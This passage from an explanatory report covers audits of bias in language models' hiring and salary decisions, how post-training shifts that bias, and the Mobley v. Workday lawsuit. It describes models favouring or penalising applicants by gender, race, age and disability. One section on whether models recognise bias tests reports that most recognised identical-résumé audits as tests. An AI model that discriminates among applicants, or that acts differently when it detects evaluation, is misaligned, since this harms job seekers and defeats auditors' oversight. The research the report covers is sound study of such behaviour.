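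The factual sentences stayed largely the same whatever the name. The fourth sentence usually did too, but it occasionally changed a good deal, especially in the three open models. For example, Llama 3.1 8B summarised the same candidate for chief executive under two names. Under an Asian woman's name, the candidate had "the ability to direct staff", which describes something the candidate could do. Under a Black man's name, the summary listed "staff management" and "fiscal accountability", which describe experience the candidate already has.

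To find out whether such differences matter, the researchers asked two models to score the applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 6, and six of the eight versions of a résumé pass. The eight versions form 28 pairs, and in 6 × 2 = 12 of them one version passes and the other fails, so the flip rate for that résumé is 12/28, or 43%. The next table gives the average flip rates for summaries by Gemma, the model whose fourth sentences varied most.

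| Model giving the score | Résumé only | Fourth sentence only | Full summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.6% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | 2.9% | 10.2% | 4.4% |

Changing the name flipped decisions most often when the scoring model was given only the fourth sentence, but no group consistently benefited. When the scoring models were given the résumés directly, they scored some groups higher on average. These differences disappeared or became negligible when the models were given only the fourth sentence. The method that treated individual applicants least consistently would therefore pass an audit of group averages.

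The danger of ordinary summaries is less clear. One scoring model had a higher flip rate with the full summary than with the résumé, and the other had a lower one. Nghiem and colleagues also found that between 72% and 88% of the cases with unusually large changes in wording were just as unstable when they reran the model without changing the name. An employer could find many of these cases by running each summary twice, without knowing anyone's race or gender.

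### More interviews but lower salaries

The preference for women in yes-or-no decisions does not extend to pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. The researchers wrote male and female versions of each résumé for six racial or ethnic groups. Work history, education and skills were identical, but the names, titles, pronouns and descriptions differed. For example, the female version would present "Ms. Danielle Reed (she/her)" as an "empathetic" professional, and the male version would present "Mr. Daniel Reed (he/him)" as a "decisive" one.

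Each model estimated salaries in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with training in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men, a difference of $756 to $2,715 a year. Differences between racial groups varied from model to model. They are also hard to interpret, because four models that were asked to identify the applicants' groups recognised the White versions as White in only 8% of answers.

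Keita and colleagues then tested the effects of the name and the wording separately. On 300 résumés, they swapped the descriptions, so that some women were "decisive" and some men "empathetic". The masculine description raised the salary in all four models, whether they acted as the ordinary recruiter or the fairness-trained expert. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it by between $911 and $1,208 in three of the four models acting as the recruiter, but made a detectable difference in only one acting as the expert. GPT-4o-mini's salary gap came from the descriptions, and the name had no significant effect in either role.

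Together, the callback and salary results suggest that a model could make a woman more likely to get an interview and then recommend paying her less. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.1 advanced women 2.12 points more often than men. In the salary experiment, a DeepSeek model acting as a recruiter suggested about 1.5% more pay for an applicant with a man's name, title and pronouns than for an otherwise identical woman. The two audits used different résumés and prompts, and possibly different versions of the model, so confirming the contrast would require testing both decisions on the same applicants. All five models in the salary experiment are also fairly old, and GPT-3.5 has since been retired.

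### When the test changes

Like the choice of task, the wording and format of the question might reverse a result. In an earlier study of charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than most of those in the other audits.

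Each model rated applicants from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no hiring decision on each, and ranked them in groups of four. The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. The models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White ones, about half the advantage found in the charity study. In the yes-or-no decisions, the callback gap was 0.2 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

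This does not necessarily contradict the gaps that Gao and colleagues found. Only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, was in both audits, and Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 hiring profiles, compared with thousands in the larger audit. The margin of error on their callback gap is under half a point, which is very narrow for about 2,400 decisions and implies that changing the name hardly ever changed the decision. If most of the 12 applicants were clearly strong or weak, the name had little chance of affecting the outcome.

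*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three models, addressed that possibility by making the candidates weaker. It also made the prompt more casual and added the kind of language employers use about cultural fit. Bias by race and gender remained very small throughout. The models preferred applicants who appeared more experienced, but most of this preference came from the way the résumés were built. The modest remainder appeared when the prompt was casual.

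A model that gives every applicant a 4 out of 5 will pass any test of equal treatment, so a finding of no bias means little unless the model can tell applicants apart. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms and found that several of those that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. *Minimal But Conditional* included a check that its models responded to real differences in quality. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in their data to test whether their analysis would detect them. It reliably detected the large ones, but not always those as small as the effects in dispute.

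### Can models tell that they are being tested?

Bias might also go undetected because a model recognises the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical résumés with names from different racial groups, the models always ranked them equal. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases, without being prompted to mention either.

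The models also ranked applicants equal when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, so these ties don't show that the models were hiding their preferences. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is the sensible answer for identical résumés. The researchers therefore relied on disguised tests, in which the four applicants differed in quality and each racial group appeared equally often at every quality level. The models described the request as a bias test in only 2% of these answers, and their rankings still showed no detectable racial preference.

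Most of the other audits asked about one applicant at a time, so the model never saw the matching résumé, but Bone and colleagues and Wang and colleagues required their models to choose between two people. A forced choice can reveal a slight preference that a tie would hide, and it resembles a real decision when only one interview is left to offer. It can also make an arbitrary habit look like a preference. In the disguised hiring tests, the applicant listed first gained an average of 0.11 places in the ranking, at least as large an effect as any that Vohra and Ravikiran found for a demographic group. Auditors can cancel out the effect of order by varying it, but a recruiter who pastes in Reed's résumé before Novak's may not think to do so.

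### Which results hold up

Rewording the prompt has changed the results little. Besides the checks on GPT-3.5, Vohra and Ravikiran tried two other versions of their rating and ranking instructions, and neither had a measurable effect on racial differences. Under one version, an apparent 0.32-point drop in Black applicants' ratings shrank to 0.01 points once the researchers corrected for the Black and White names having been attached to different applications. Having the model return its decision as a command to other software, as an automated hiring system might, made no difference either.

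Changing the task matters more. The preference for women appears in interview decisions and in ratings of teachers, and Arcuschin and colleagues also found it in decisions on loans and university admissions. It reverses in salary estimates, and in *Minimal But Conditional* it was absent or close to zero. The preference for Black-named applicants is even less consistent, since about half of the later models in the largest of these yes-or-no audits did not clearly show it. The most repeatable result is that none of these audits found a recent chatbot that clearly favoured White applicants in interview decisions when names signalled race.

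That result may not extend to more explicit signals of group membership. In *Minimal But Conditional*, the open-weight model reacted to a few explicit statements of minority status, although bias by race was otherwise very small. Audits that state a disability, or give a graduation year as a sign of age, have found larger effects, some of them against the groups concerned. Several of those audits also tested the models before post-training.

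## Does human feedback cause the bias in hiring decisions?

Two research teams have each given the same hiring choices to ten pairs of models, with a base model and the assistant built from it in each pair. These comparisons can show that something in post-training changed the decisions. To attribute the change to human preferences, researchers would also need to show that the decisions differ with other annotators or instructions.

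### Ten models before and after post-training

Wang and colleagues tested 29 models on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they used government data to invent 100 candidates with realistic education, experience and skills. They made eight versions of each candidate's résumé, differing only in the stated gender, race and disability status. Each model then chose between two different candidates 400 times per occupation, or 70,800 times in all. Because the candidates in each pair differed in qualifications as well as demographics, the researchers could estimate how much each attribute influenced the choice.

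Nineteen of the models form ten pairs of a base model and a post-trained version, since two of the post-trained versions share a base. In these pairs, post-training increased the advantage of women by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large mainly because the base models' preferences were small.

The underlying estimates are log odds, where 0 means no preference. For women, the estimate rose from 0.026 to 0.126. If *b* is this number, the chance that a model picks a woman over an otherwise identical man is

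$$P(\text{woman chosen}) = \frac{e^{b}}{e^{b} + 1}$$

The table applies the formula to all three groups.

| Candidate and identical rival | Log odds before | Log odds after | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman against man | +0.026 | +0.126 | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Black against White | +0.019 | +0.096 | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Disabled against non-disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 49.1% | 47.8% |

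If 100 women each competed against an identical man, the base models would pick about 51 of them and the post-trained models about 53.

All 20 post-trained models in the full set favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. Some models favoured disabled candidates and others disadvantaged them, with an average penalty of 6%. Human employers penalise disabled applicants far more, giving them 41% fewer positive responses in a review of field experiments that Wang and colleagues use as a benchmark.

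### A new preference or a more decisive model?

The base models chose almost at random. Post-training multiplied the weight of every qualification by 3.4 to 4.5, so it may simply have taught the models to do the task. Once a model starts using the information on a résumé, all of it counts for more, including gender.

One way to allow for this is to express each preference in years of education. Being a woman was worth 1.2 extra years of education in the base models (0.0255 divided by 0.0214, the weight of one year) and 1.3 in the post-trained models. The advantage for Black candidates rose from 0.9 years to 1.0, and the disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9. The pattern is the same when the preferences are expressed in years of work experience. Wang and colleagues do not report these ratios, and they are rough because the base models' response to education was weak and therefore hard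 to measure.

The ten pairs are good evidence that post-training makes gender, race and disability matter more to the outcome, but much weaker evidence that it taught the models to value women more, or disabled people less, relative to everything else on the résumé. The difference matters to developers because new annotators might not remove the bias if post-training only amplified a leaning from pretraining.

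Post-training amplified the biases unevenly. The post-trained models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates extra credit for general skills, but this bonus grew least for disabled candidates. When a résumé showed no work experience, post-training added a penalty for all three groups. It also increased the advantage for women in better-paid occupations and the penalty for disabled candidates in occupations where more disabled people work.

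### Looking for the source of the disability penalty

Of the three model families in these pairs (Llama, Qwen and Olmo), only Olmo 3 has fully public training data. Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the safety conversations in its fine-tuning data. Disability came up nearly as often as gender or race, but conversations about how disabled people are seen or treated were 22% less common than similar conversations about gender and 33% less common than those about race. Conversations that argued for disabled people's equal standing were 34% less common than those that did so for gender and 40% less common than those that did so for race.

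A model plausibly learns less about treating disabled people fairly when its training data rarely discuss the subject. But the safety conversations make up only 5% of the fine-tuning data, and three groups are too few to establish a pattern. Nobody has retrained the model with more material about disability to see whether the penalty shrinks.

In a second analysis, the researchers gave the larger Olmo 3 model (32 billion parameters) two résumés and changed one attribute of the first candidate, for instance from non-disabled to disabled. At each layer of the network, they measured how far this change pushed the model's internal state towards the answer "1", and subtracted the base model's result from the post-trained model's. The difference was close to zero in the early layers. At the last layer it was +0.44 for race, +0.27 for gender and −0.08 for disability.

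The last layer determines the answer almost directly, so this result largely restates the model's choices. It does show that the three groups diverge only in the deeper layers, but it can't identify the training examples responsible.

### Older applicants lose ground

Bone and colleagues drew their ten pairs from ten developers, including Google, IBM and Mistral, so their results depend less on any one company's methods. They tested for bias by race, gender and age, but not disability.

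The most consistent change was against older applicants. Base models picked them 2.1 percentage points less often than otherwise identical younger applicants, and post-training widened the gap by another 3.6 points. The gap grew in eight of the ten models. In IBM's Granite 4 it went from zero to 10 points, while in Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5 it shrank by 1.2 and 1.7 points. When the models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, post-training also shifted scores against older applicants, though only by 0.075 points.

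The shift on race was much less robust. Post-training raised the callback rate of Black applicants by 1.5 points relative to White applicants, but this came almost entirely from Gemma 3 and Granite 4. The base versions of those two models picked Black applicants about 7 points less often than White applicants, and post-training removed that gap. Without those two models, the average shift was close to zero. Women gained 1.1 points relative to men, and about half of that came from one Nvidia model, whose preference for women rose from 3.3 points to 9.8. Without that model, the gain was 0.5 points, which was still statistically significant.

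Decisiveness may also explain part of the age result. Four of the base models (Ernie 4.5, Falcon H1, GLM 4 and Qwen 3.5) already responded strongly to how well an applicant's skills matched the vacancy. The age penalty grew in two of these and shrank in the other two, for an average increase of between 1 and 2 points. The penalty grew in all six base models that responded less to skills, by about 5 points on average.

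The age signal is also ambiguous. The profiles gave a job title, a degree, a list of skills and a graduation year, but no employment dates. If only Danielle Reed's graduation year changes, from 2018 to 1995, she has taken 23 years longer to reach the same job. A model could rate her lower for slow progress rather than for her age, although older applicants would lose out either way.

### Rejected by nine models out of ten

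If employers use different models, an applicant whom one model rejects may do better with another. Bone and colleagues measured how often nearly every model rejects the same applicant. They call an applicant systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models pick that person in fewer than half of the 20 runs. If each model's result were a coin toss, about 1% of applicants would be systemically excluded. If all ten models always agreed, about half would be, since every choice between two people has a loser. The actual rate was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones.

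Most of this increase came from models agreeing about applicants' qualifications, and it is not evidence of bias when every model rejects a weaker applicant. Setting demographics aside, the average correlation between two models' choices rose by 0.38, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09.

The differences between groups are evidence of bias, because each applicant appeared in eight demographic versions with the same qualifications. Across nearly all the post-trained models, the rejection rate was 20.1% for the older versions and 14.5% for the younger ones. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, compared with 2.9% to 8.3% for the base models. The gap between the highest and lowest rates therefore grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the highest rate fell from nearly three times the lowest to less than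 twice.

These rates don't predict how many people would fail to find work. Each applicant faced the same rival for the same vacancy in all ten models, whereas real applicants meet different rivals at different firms. The rates also depend heavily on the format. When the models rated applicants individually, the exclusion rate for every group was below 1% with the base models and between 47% and 55% with the post-trained ones.

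### Where in post-training the change appears

Olmo's intermediate versions are public, so Bone and colleagues could repeat their test after each stage of post-training. The table shows the difference in callback rate, in percentage points, between each group and its comparison group.

| Version of Olmo (32B) | Older applicants | Women | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −5.1 | +2.6 | +2.0 |
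| After supervised fine-tuning | −10.1 | +2.6 | −0.4 |
| After DPO | −9.4 | +2.3 | −0.2 |
| After RLVR | −9.3 | +2.4 | −0.1 |

The age penalty doubled during supervised fine-tuning. It then fell slightly during DPO, the stage that uses preference data, and hardly changed during RLVR. Greater decisiveness can't explain all of this, because the model's other preferences didn't all grow during fine-tuning. The weight it gave to matching skills rose by about half, but its preference for women did not change and its preference for Black applicants disappeared.

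The result for race seems to conflict with the internal analysis by Wang and colleagues, in which post-training made a model of the same family and size more favourable to Black candidates. But one study stated the candidate's race in a block of personal information on the résumé, while the other indicated it only through a name such as Lakisha Washington. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to respond to the words "Black or African American" but not to respond in the same way to a name.

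Gadhia and colleagues tested a smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, at the same stages of training. They asked it for stories about people in 15 occupations without stating the person's gender, then checked which gender the model had assumed. The odds that the character was a woman were 2.3 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.8 times after DPO and 3.1 times after RLVR. If half of the base model's characters were women, the share of women after these stages would be 70%, 73% and 76%.

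Although the estimate rose at every stage, the margins of error for the last three versions overlap heavily, so only the increase from the base model is clear. The prompt also changed at that point, and the new wording may account for part of the increase. There is no obvious explanation in the training data. Words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men in the fine-tuning examples, and mentions of the 15 occupations mostly concerned men.

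Occupational stereotypes also persisted even as female characters became more common. Compared with an artist, a secretary had eight times the odds of being a woman, and a carpenter had less than 1% of the odds.

Other traits appear at other stages. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) gave Olmo models an unfinished message in which a coin toss decides whether the user will request a harmless or a harmful task. The base model treated the coin as fair. The finished chat model expected the side that led to the harmless task, a tendency that appeared during DPO, not supervised fine-tuning. It never appeared in a related model that went through the same stages but whose preference data ranked the quality of reasoning. DPO can therefore give a model a new preference that carries over to an unusual situation, apparently if the comparisons concern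 relevant behaviour. Hiring decisions may have changed little at this stage simply because Olmo's comparisons contained little that was relevant to hiring.

### Stereotypes that post-training leaves in place

Tests that don't ask the model for a decision suggest that post-training has little effect on bias. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied more than 780 saved versions of models, some from the first steps of pretraining, in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. They compared the probability a model gave to a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling Italians lazy, with the probability it gave to the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy".

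In the smallest Olmo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still learning basic language skills. It then stayed roughly level through the rest of pretraining and all the later stages. The model also tended to prefer stereotyped wording more strongly when that wording was more common in the pretraining text, so the associations probably come from that text.

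Yahia and colleagues then tested whether post-training had changed the internal basis of these preferences in three small models. They scrambled the word for the group, which weakened the preference, then restored the preference by copying in part of the network's internal state from an undisturbed run. States from the base model worked about as well in the post-trained model as its own did, and vice versa. Post-training changed the strength of some stereotypes, but not in a consistent direction. Stereotypes about professions grew by 14% in Olmo 2 and 10% in Qwen 2.5, and shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2.

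An experiment with human comparisons addresses the question about annotators more directly. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness, in which people had chosen between a model's answers. They used DPO and two other preference methods. In several versions they skipped supervised fine-tuning, so preference training was the only change.

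Researchers measured what they call covert bias by showing the model a tweet in African American English or standard American English, followed by the words "He is", and comparing the probabilities it gave to various personality traits and occupations. The prompt doesn't state anyone's race, much like a résumé on which the name is the only clue to it.

Preference training barely changed the overall pattern. Almost every version of the model linked African American English with less prestigious jobs, both before and after training, when the tweets differed in content as well as dialect. Training for three times as long, or on two other preference datasets, made little difference. Translating the training data into African American English changed the scores somewhat, but not the pattern. Bias was easier to change when the prompt named a racial group.

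This is evidence against the idea that any human feedback will change how a model matches people to jobs. Feedback that addresses the subject could still have an effect, and Barnhart and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3 had much more post-training, and its pattern became flatter, but nearly all the traits, good and bad, were now more strongly linked with standard English.

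### Why the tests disagree

The results disagree partly because the studies use different models, but the tests also measure different things. Suppose a model has learned from its pretraining text that payroll administrators are usually women. In a sentence test, it will assign "she" a higher probability than "he" after a mention of payroll. In a story test, it will write the character as a woman. Neither result determines whether it will choose Danielle Reed over Daniel Reed when both have six years of experience. Post-training could leave the association unchanged and still change what the model does when a recruiter asks for a decision.

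A model can also hold information about a group that its decisions don't reveal. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity related to expertise and found that strengthening or weakening it changed how often a model hired applicants. This activity differed between demographic groups even where the hiring decisions did not show the difference. An audit of decisions could therefore miss bias that a test of the model's internal activity could find.

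The base models are another source of disagreement. In a sentence test, a base model and an assistant can both assign a probability to the same text. A hiring test requires the model to follow an instruction, which base models do badly. Some of the apparent effect of post-training on hiring must therefore come from the model getting better at following instructions. Comparing Olmo's fine-tuned version with its later versions avoids most of this problem, since all of them can follow instructions, and the hiring results hardly changed between those versions.

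### The overcorrection hypothesis

A popular explanation for the preference for women and Black applicants is that developers train models to avoid prejudice and the models overcorrect. Gao and colleagues say the changes in the direction of bias across model generations are consistent with changes in post-training, but they audited only finished models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) calls a related pattern "prosocial overcorrection". When the wording was inclusive, most of the models it tested scored non-White candidates higher than White ones, by as much as 2.03 points for Gemma 3. When the wording hinted at exclusion, Mistral's model scored non-White candidates 1.27 points lower than White ones. These results show that wording can trigger a preference, but not when in training the model acquired it.

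The comparisons with base models only partly fit the overcorrection hypothesis, which implies that a model starts with a prejudice that training reduces and then reverses. The base models tested by Wang and colleagues already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates. Two models tested by Bone and colleagues did start with a clear penalty for Black applicants, but post-training reduced that penalty to about zero without reversing it much. In Olmo, fine-tuning removed an advantage for Black-named applicants.

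The results for disability and age are also hard for the hypothesis to explain, because post-training worsened the position of both groups. Supporters could reply that developers concentrate on racism and sexism, so models learn to compensate only for those. Olmo's safety data contains little material on disability, which is consistent with that reply. Researchers could test it by fine-tuning two copies of a model, one with the safety conversations about race and gender and one without, then giving both the same résumés.

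### Post-training is more than human preferences

If post-training changes hiring decisions, the cause could be the example answers, the preference data, the automatically checked tasks or the method of training. The ten-pair comparisons do not separate their effects. Attributing the change to human preferences would require evidence about the stage that uses preference data, and evidence that the preferences came from people.

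The most detailed evidence comes from Olmo. Its age penalty appeared during supervised fine-tuning, before the model was trained on any comparisons, so annotators choosing between answers can't have directly caused the jump. Models also made most of the later comparisons.

Human annotators could have contributed to the bias indirectly. Developers now fine-tune models on many example answers written by other language models, which annotators' choices may have shaped. If an older assistant learned from its annotators to prefer energetic, up-to-date answers, a newer model that imitates it could learn the same preference without any annotators of its own. Tracing this would require the training history of every model that supplied examples, which companies rarely publish. Meta and Alibaba have not released the preference data behind Llama and Qwen, which supply eight of the ten pairs in the comparison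 by Wang and colleagues, so outsiders can't check how much of that data came from people.

A model's bias can depend on the training method as well as the data. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) tested embedding models, which employers use to match applicants with jobs. Training a model to imitate another model's outputs increased its measured gender bias, while training the same starting model to give yes-or-no classifications produced no detectable change. Embedding models are not chatbots, but the result suggests that changes in bias after training don't always come from annotators.

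### The missing experiment

A direct test would change only the annotators or their instructions and then measure the model's hiring decisions. No published experiment appears to have done this. Ali and colleagues came closest by training copies of the same models on different groups' ratings, but they scored the resulting models for toxicity and emotional awareness.

Researchers could start from a version of Olmo that has been through supervised fine-tuning but has not yet been trained on comparisons. Unlike a base model, this version can already follow a recruiter's instructions. They would write one set of prompts, including some about jobs and applicants, with two fixed answers each, and have several teams of annotators judge all of them. Every team has to judge the same answers because different answers can change what a model learns even if the annotators' views stay the same.

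Coyne separates the choice of annotators from the instructions they receive, and the experiment could vary both. Half the teams might consist of people over 50 and half of people under 30. Within each age group, half the teams would be told to prefer answers that judge applicants on qualifications alone, and half to prefer answers that also take account of under-represented groups. Each of the four combinations would need several teams, since two teams with the same demographics can disagree because they contain different individuals. The researchers would then train a copy of the model on each team's choices, using identical settings. They would repeat the training a few times to measure how much the results vary by chance, and train another copy on randomly assigned choices.

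Researchers would then run the same paired-résumé audit on every copy, with closely matched applicants and separate signals of gender, race, age and disability. The audit should also measure how strongly each copy responds to qualifications, so that researchers do not mistake a more decisive model for a more prejudiced one. Gao and colleagues used 24,024 pairs per model. If a copy treated the two applicants differently in, say, 12% of that many pairs, its callback gap would have a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The audit could then reliably detect a difference of about 1 point between two copies.

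If the copies trained under different instructions had different callback gaps, the people who write the guidelines would bear much of the responsibility. If the gaps depended on which team had judged the answers, it would matter who was recruited to judge them. If every copy shifted by the same amount, including the one trained on random choices, the answers or the training method would be more likely causes than anyone's preferences.

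## What has happened in real hiring, and what does the law require?

Rejected applicants rarely know whether software screened them, and they can't see how it treated other applicants. That helps explain why there have been few lawsuits over these tools, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The best-known disputes involve older technology or tools whose workings are undisclosed. No court appears to have found that a language model trained on human feedback discriminated against a job applicant.

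### Disputes that predate chatbots

In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Engineers corrected that fault but couldn't be sure the tool wouldn't discriminate against women in other ways. The bias came from Amazon's own records, not from RLHF, which reached commercial products years after Amazon gave up on the project.

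iTutorGroup, which recruited online English tutors, paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a case brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. A fixed age limit doesn't need a language model. One applicant discovered the problem by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview, which amounts to a paired-résumé audit with a single pair. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing.

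### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination that a biased model might cause. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately excludes one group, whatever the employer intended.

A disparate treatment claim normally depends on intent. If a model rejects Danielle Reed and advances Daniel with the same record, it is unsettled whose intent counts when neither the employer nor the software vendor wanted the name to matter. A disparate impact claim avoids that difficulty. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) lists what a plaintiff has to show: a significant disparity, the specific practice at issue, and a causal link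 between the two. The employer can still win by justifying the practice. For race and sex, it must show that the practice is job-related and a business necessity, while for age it needs only a reasonable factor other than age.

A common first check for disparate impact is the impact ratio, which divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in guidelines in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is generally evidence of adverse impact. If a tool advances 60% of men and 42% of women, the ratio is 0.42/0.60, or 0.70, which is below the threshold. If it advances 30% of men and 27% of women, the ratio is 0.90 and the tool passes.

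The tool that passes could still be changing its decisions because of names. Suppose 1,000 women apply and it advances 270. An auditor reruns their applications under men's names, and the tool now advances 60 women it had rejected and rejects 30 it had advanced. The total rises to 300, which matches the men's rate of 30%, so the names account for the whole gap. The 60 women who lost an interview because of their names have a complaint that can't be seen from the ratio.

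The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, partly because it ignores the number of applicants. With 50 men and 50 women, selection rates of 60% and 42% fail the rule but could easily arise by chance. With 10,000 of each, rates of 30% and 27% pass, but the difference would almost certainly not arise by chance. The guidelines allow agencies to treat these smaller differences as adverse impact if they are significant. The rule is also lenient towards tools that reject few people. A tool that advances 95% of men and 80% of women passes with a ratio of 0.84, although it rejects women four times as often.

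Most gaps that audits have found in current chatbots are too small to break the rule, but Gao and colleagues found a preference for women in Claude 3 Haiku that was just large enough to break it.

### What Derek Mobley alleges

The most important US case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley brought in February 2023 against Workday, whose software manages job applications for thousands of employers. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected every time. The federal judge in charge of the case summarises his allegations in a ruling, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024). Mobley says he applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and was rejected less than an hour later. He says he also applied for a job at Hewlett Packard that allegedly matched the one he was already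 doing there as a contractor, and was turned down the next month.

Mobley's résumé lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, so it signals race, sex and age without naming them, much like the fictional résumés in audits. He also alleges that personality tests on the platform disadvantage people with depression.

Workday denies discriminating. In a statement to Reuters, it said that its technology considers only qualifications and that its tools don't make hiring decisions.

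A long run of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination by itself. The plaintiffs in the Workday case cite testimony that employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). With about one offer for every 13 applications, many people must have had long runs of rejections for ordinary reasons.

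### What the judge has decided

So far, the court has ruled on which claims may go ahead, not on whether Workday's tools discriminate. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, describes a motion to dismiss as basically a legal "So what?" The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and considers whether they would mean the company broke the law.

The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him try again. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the court thought his own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity. The complaint also didn't make clear whose use of the tools was supposed to be discriminatory.

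In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed part of Mobley's amended complaint to proceed. Workday had argued that discrimination law didn't cover it because it was only a software vendor. Lin ruled that it could be liable as an agent of the employers, who can't escape the law by delegating hiring to another company. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC had supported Mobley. Lin let the disparate impact claims on race, age and disability continue, but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate.

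In May 2025, Lin provisionally let people aged 40 or over join the age claim as a group, called a collective, which covers applications since September 24, 2020. The only immediate effect was that potential members would receive notice of the case. Workday suggested that the group might include "hundreds of millions" of people, but Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason not to notify them. That July, she refused to exclude people whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday acquired in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025).

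Workday then argued that the federal age law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, HR Dive reports. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have agreed with Workday's reading, so the age claim could still fail on appeal. Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately, but Lin refused, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

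By then the case had grown to include three more named plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination. On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled that Workday must face claims under California's discrimination law even from people who live and apply for jobs elsewhere. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she relied on the allegation that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software uses signs of illness, such as medical leave, to screen out disabled applicants, a kind of bias that an audit would miss if it only swapped names.

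Lin dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it. For the same reason, she struck out the argument that Workday was liable as an employer that uses the tools to choose its own staff.

### The dispute over evidence

To win, the plaintiffs need data on who applied, which features scored them and what happened next, but they have had trouble getting it. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday could still tell customers that it tests for bias. The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant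 records, because Workday had no right to demand them from its customers. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the records. The plaintiffs did win access to reports on Workday's own workforce, because the company uses the same tools when it hires.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of those people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the available data doesn't include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

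Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report being rejected or ignored by 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and by nearly 500 that had not. This makes the rejections weaker evidence that the software is biased, but it doesn't show that the software is fair, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will have been rejected by all kinds of employers. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at employers with the features on and at employers with them off, which requires the missing data on age.

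The hearing on both motions is set for March 9, 2027. If Lin grants Workday's request to break up the age collective, its members would have to sue individually, and few people can afford an expert to analyse a screening tool over one lost job.

### Is human feedback at issue in the Workday case?

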